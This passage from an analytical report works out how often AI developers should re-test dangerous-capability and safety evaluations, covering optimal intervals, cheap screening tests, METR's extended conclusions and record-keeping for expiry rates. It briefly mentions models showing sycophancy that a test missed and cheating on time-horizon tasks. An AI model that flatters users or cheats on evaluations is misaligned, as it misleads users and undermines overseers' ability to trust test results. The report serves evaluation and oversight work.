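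monthly loss = c/T + λhT/2

The loss is smallest where its derivative, −c/T² + λh/2, equals zero, so

T = √(2c / (λh))

With c = 1, λ = 0.1 and h = 10, the re-test interval T is √2, or about 1.4 months. Testing and harm then each cost about 0.71 a month, for a total of 1.41. If λ doubles to 0.2, T falls by only about 30%, to 1.0 month, because it varies inversely with the square root of λ.

For the same reason, rough estimates are good enough. Testing every 2.8 months, half as often as the formula recommends, raises the total loss by only 25%. A developer could underestimate λ by a factor of four without increasing the loss by more than that.

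The formula assumes that λ and h stay constant, that every test gives the right answer immediately, and that the developer fixes the problem as soon as a test finds it. It also treats λT as small. Without that approximation, the result is 1.5 months instead of 1.4.

The assumption that tests give immediate answers matters most. If each test takes r months to produce an answer and a fix, people rely on an expired result for r months longer, which adds λhr to the monthly loss. In the example, a one-month delay adds 1.0, more than the total cost of testing. A trial that takes eight months from start to publication would add 8. Making tests faster can therefore reduce the loss more than running them more often.

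The formula also shows that periodic testing can't be the main protection against very serious harms. If h is 1,000 instead of 10, the best interval is about four days, roughly the time AISI had for testing Opus 4.6. The developer then has to limit what the model can do between tests.

We can also start from a company's existing schedule and work out how much harm would justify it. xAI (2026) promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, with optional smaller evaluations at trigger points. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the company relies on the annual assessment alone. Calculated without the approximation, a yearly interval is best only if the harm from relying on an expired result for a month is about 0.3 times the cost of the assessment. That harm estimate seems far too low for a widely used model, so the schedule makes sense only if the smaller evaluations catch most of the expiries.

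Re-testing after logged changes also lengthens the best fixed interval. If half of all expiries follow a logged change and the developer re-tests after every such change, the scheduled tests have to catch only the other half. λ for that half is 0.05, and the best interval rises to 2.0 months.

### Cheap tests that trigger expensive ones

A developer can run a quick test often and a full test only when the quick one gives a worrying result. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic set thresholds of this kind on automated tests of long virology tasks. It treated a score below 50% as ruling out the dangerous ability, a score above 80% as a sign that the model had it, and a score in between as a reason for more evaluation. Anthropic ran its slower trials with human participants on an earlier version of the model, then compared that version with the released one on automated tests to argue that the trial results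 applied to both.

Suppose a full test costs 1 and a quick test costs 0.05. The developer runs the quick test every month, and it flags 90% of expired results and 10% of valid ones. If λ is 0.1, the quick test triggers a full test in about 18% of months (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), so testing costs 0.23 a month. An expired result stays in use for about 0.61 months on average, which adds 0.61 a month in harm. Testing and harm together come to 0.84 a month, compared with 1.41 for full tests alone.

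This assumes that if the quick test misses an expired result one month, it has an independent 90% chance of catching it the next. If the test has a blind spot, as OpenAI's tests had for sycophancy, it will miss the same 10% of expiries every time. The developer then also needs to schedule full tests regardless of the quick tests' results. With λ at 0.01 for expiries in the blind spot, the formula gives one full test every 4.5 months. The total loss rises to about 1.13, still a fifth less than with full tests alone.

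The savings disappear if the quick test is so easy that every model scores too high to rule out the dangerous ability, because the developer then pays for both tests each time. Anthropic reported that its automated biology tests for the higher danger level were largely saturated and could no longer rule the ability out, so it relied mainly on expert testing and trials with people.

Another way to reduce the work of re-testing is to check only whether an earlier argument still applies. METR had already concluded that small steps beyond GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it studied, so when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it asked whether the new model was a small step. The model's measured time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and OpenAI supplied assurances about how it had trained the model. METR then extended its conclusion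 for six months, using a worst-case forecast that time horizons would reach about 13 hours by April 2026. It warned that the forecast could fail if the trend broke. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had a time horizon of about 6 hours with cheating counted as failure.

### Records needed to estimate the chance of expiry

A developer could estimate λ from its own past re-tests. If it repeats tests every T months and finds that k of n results no longer hold, then

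λ = −ln(1 − k/n) / T

The logarithm is needed because the developer learns only that a result expired at some point between two tests. If 12 of 50 results have expired after six months, λ is about 4.6% a month, with a 95% interval from about 2.6% to 7.8%. With c = 1 and h = 10, the best interval between tests is 2.1 months, with a range of 1.6 to 2.8 months from the uncertainty in λ. Fifty re-tests would be enough to set a reasonable schedule if the 50 results were similar enough to share one rate.

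The record of each re-test would need to include the original claim and its threshold, the exact configuration, both dates, the reason for re-testing, and whether the claim still held. The reason matters because re-tests that follow an alarm find more expired results than routine ones. To estimate λ for a fixed schedule, the developer should use the routine re-tests, including those where nothing had changed. Where possible, it should also repeat the new test on the old configuration to distinguish results that expired from those that were wrong from the start. The developer should estimate λ separately for capability and behaviour claims.

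The method also has to stay the same between tests. In one of Anthropic's trials, experts using a model to write a laboratory protocol for a virus averaged 8.4 critical failures with Claude Opus 4, 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. But the groups had two, four and three days respectively, so the differences may be due to the time allowed as much as to the models. Anthropic also lowered the average number of critical failures needed to rule out the danger from 4.5 to 1.8. All three models pass under either limit, but a model that averaged 3 would pass only under the new one. A record that gave only the verdicts would therefore show the safety result as expired or still valid depending on which limit was used.
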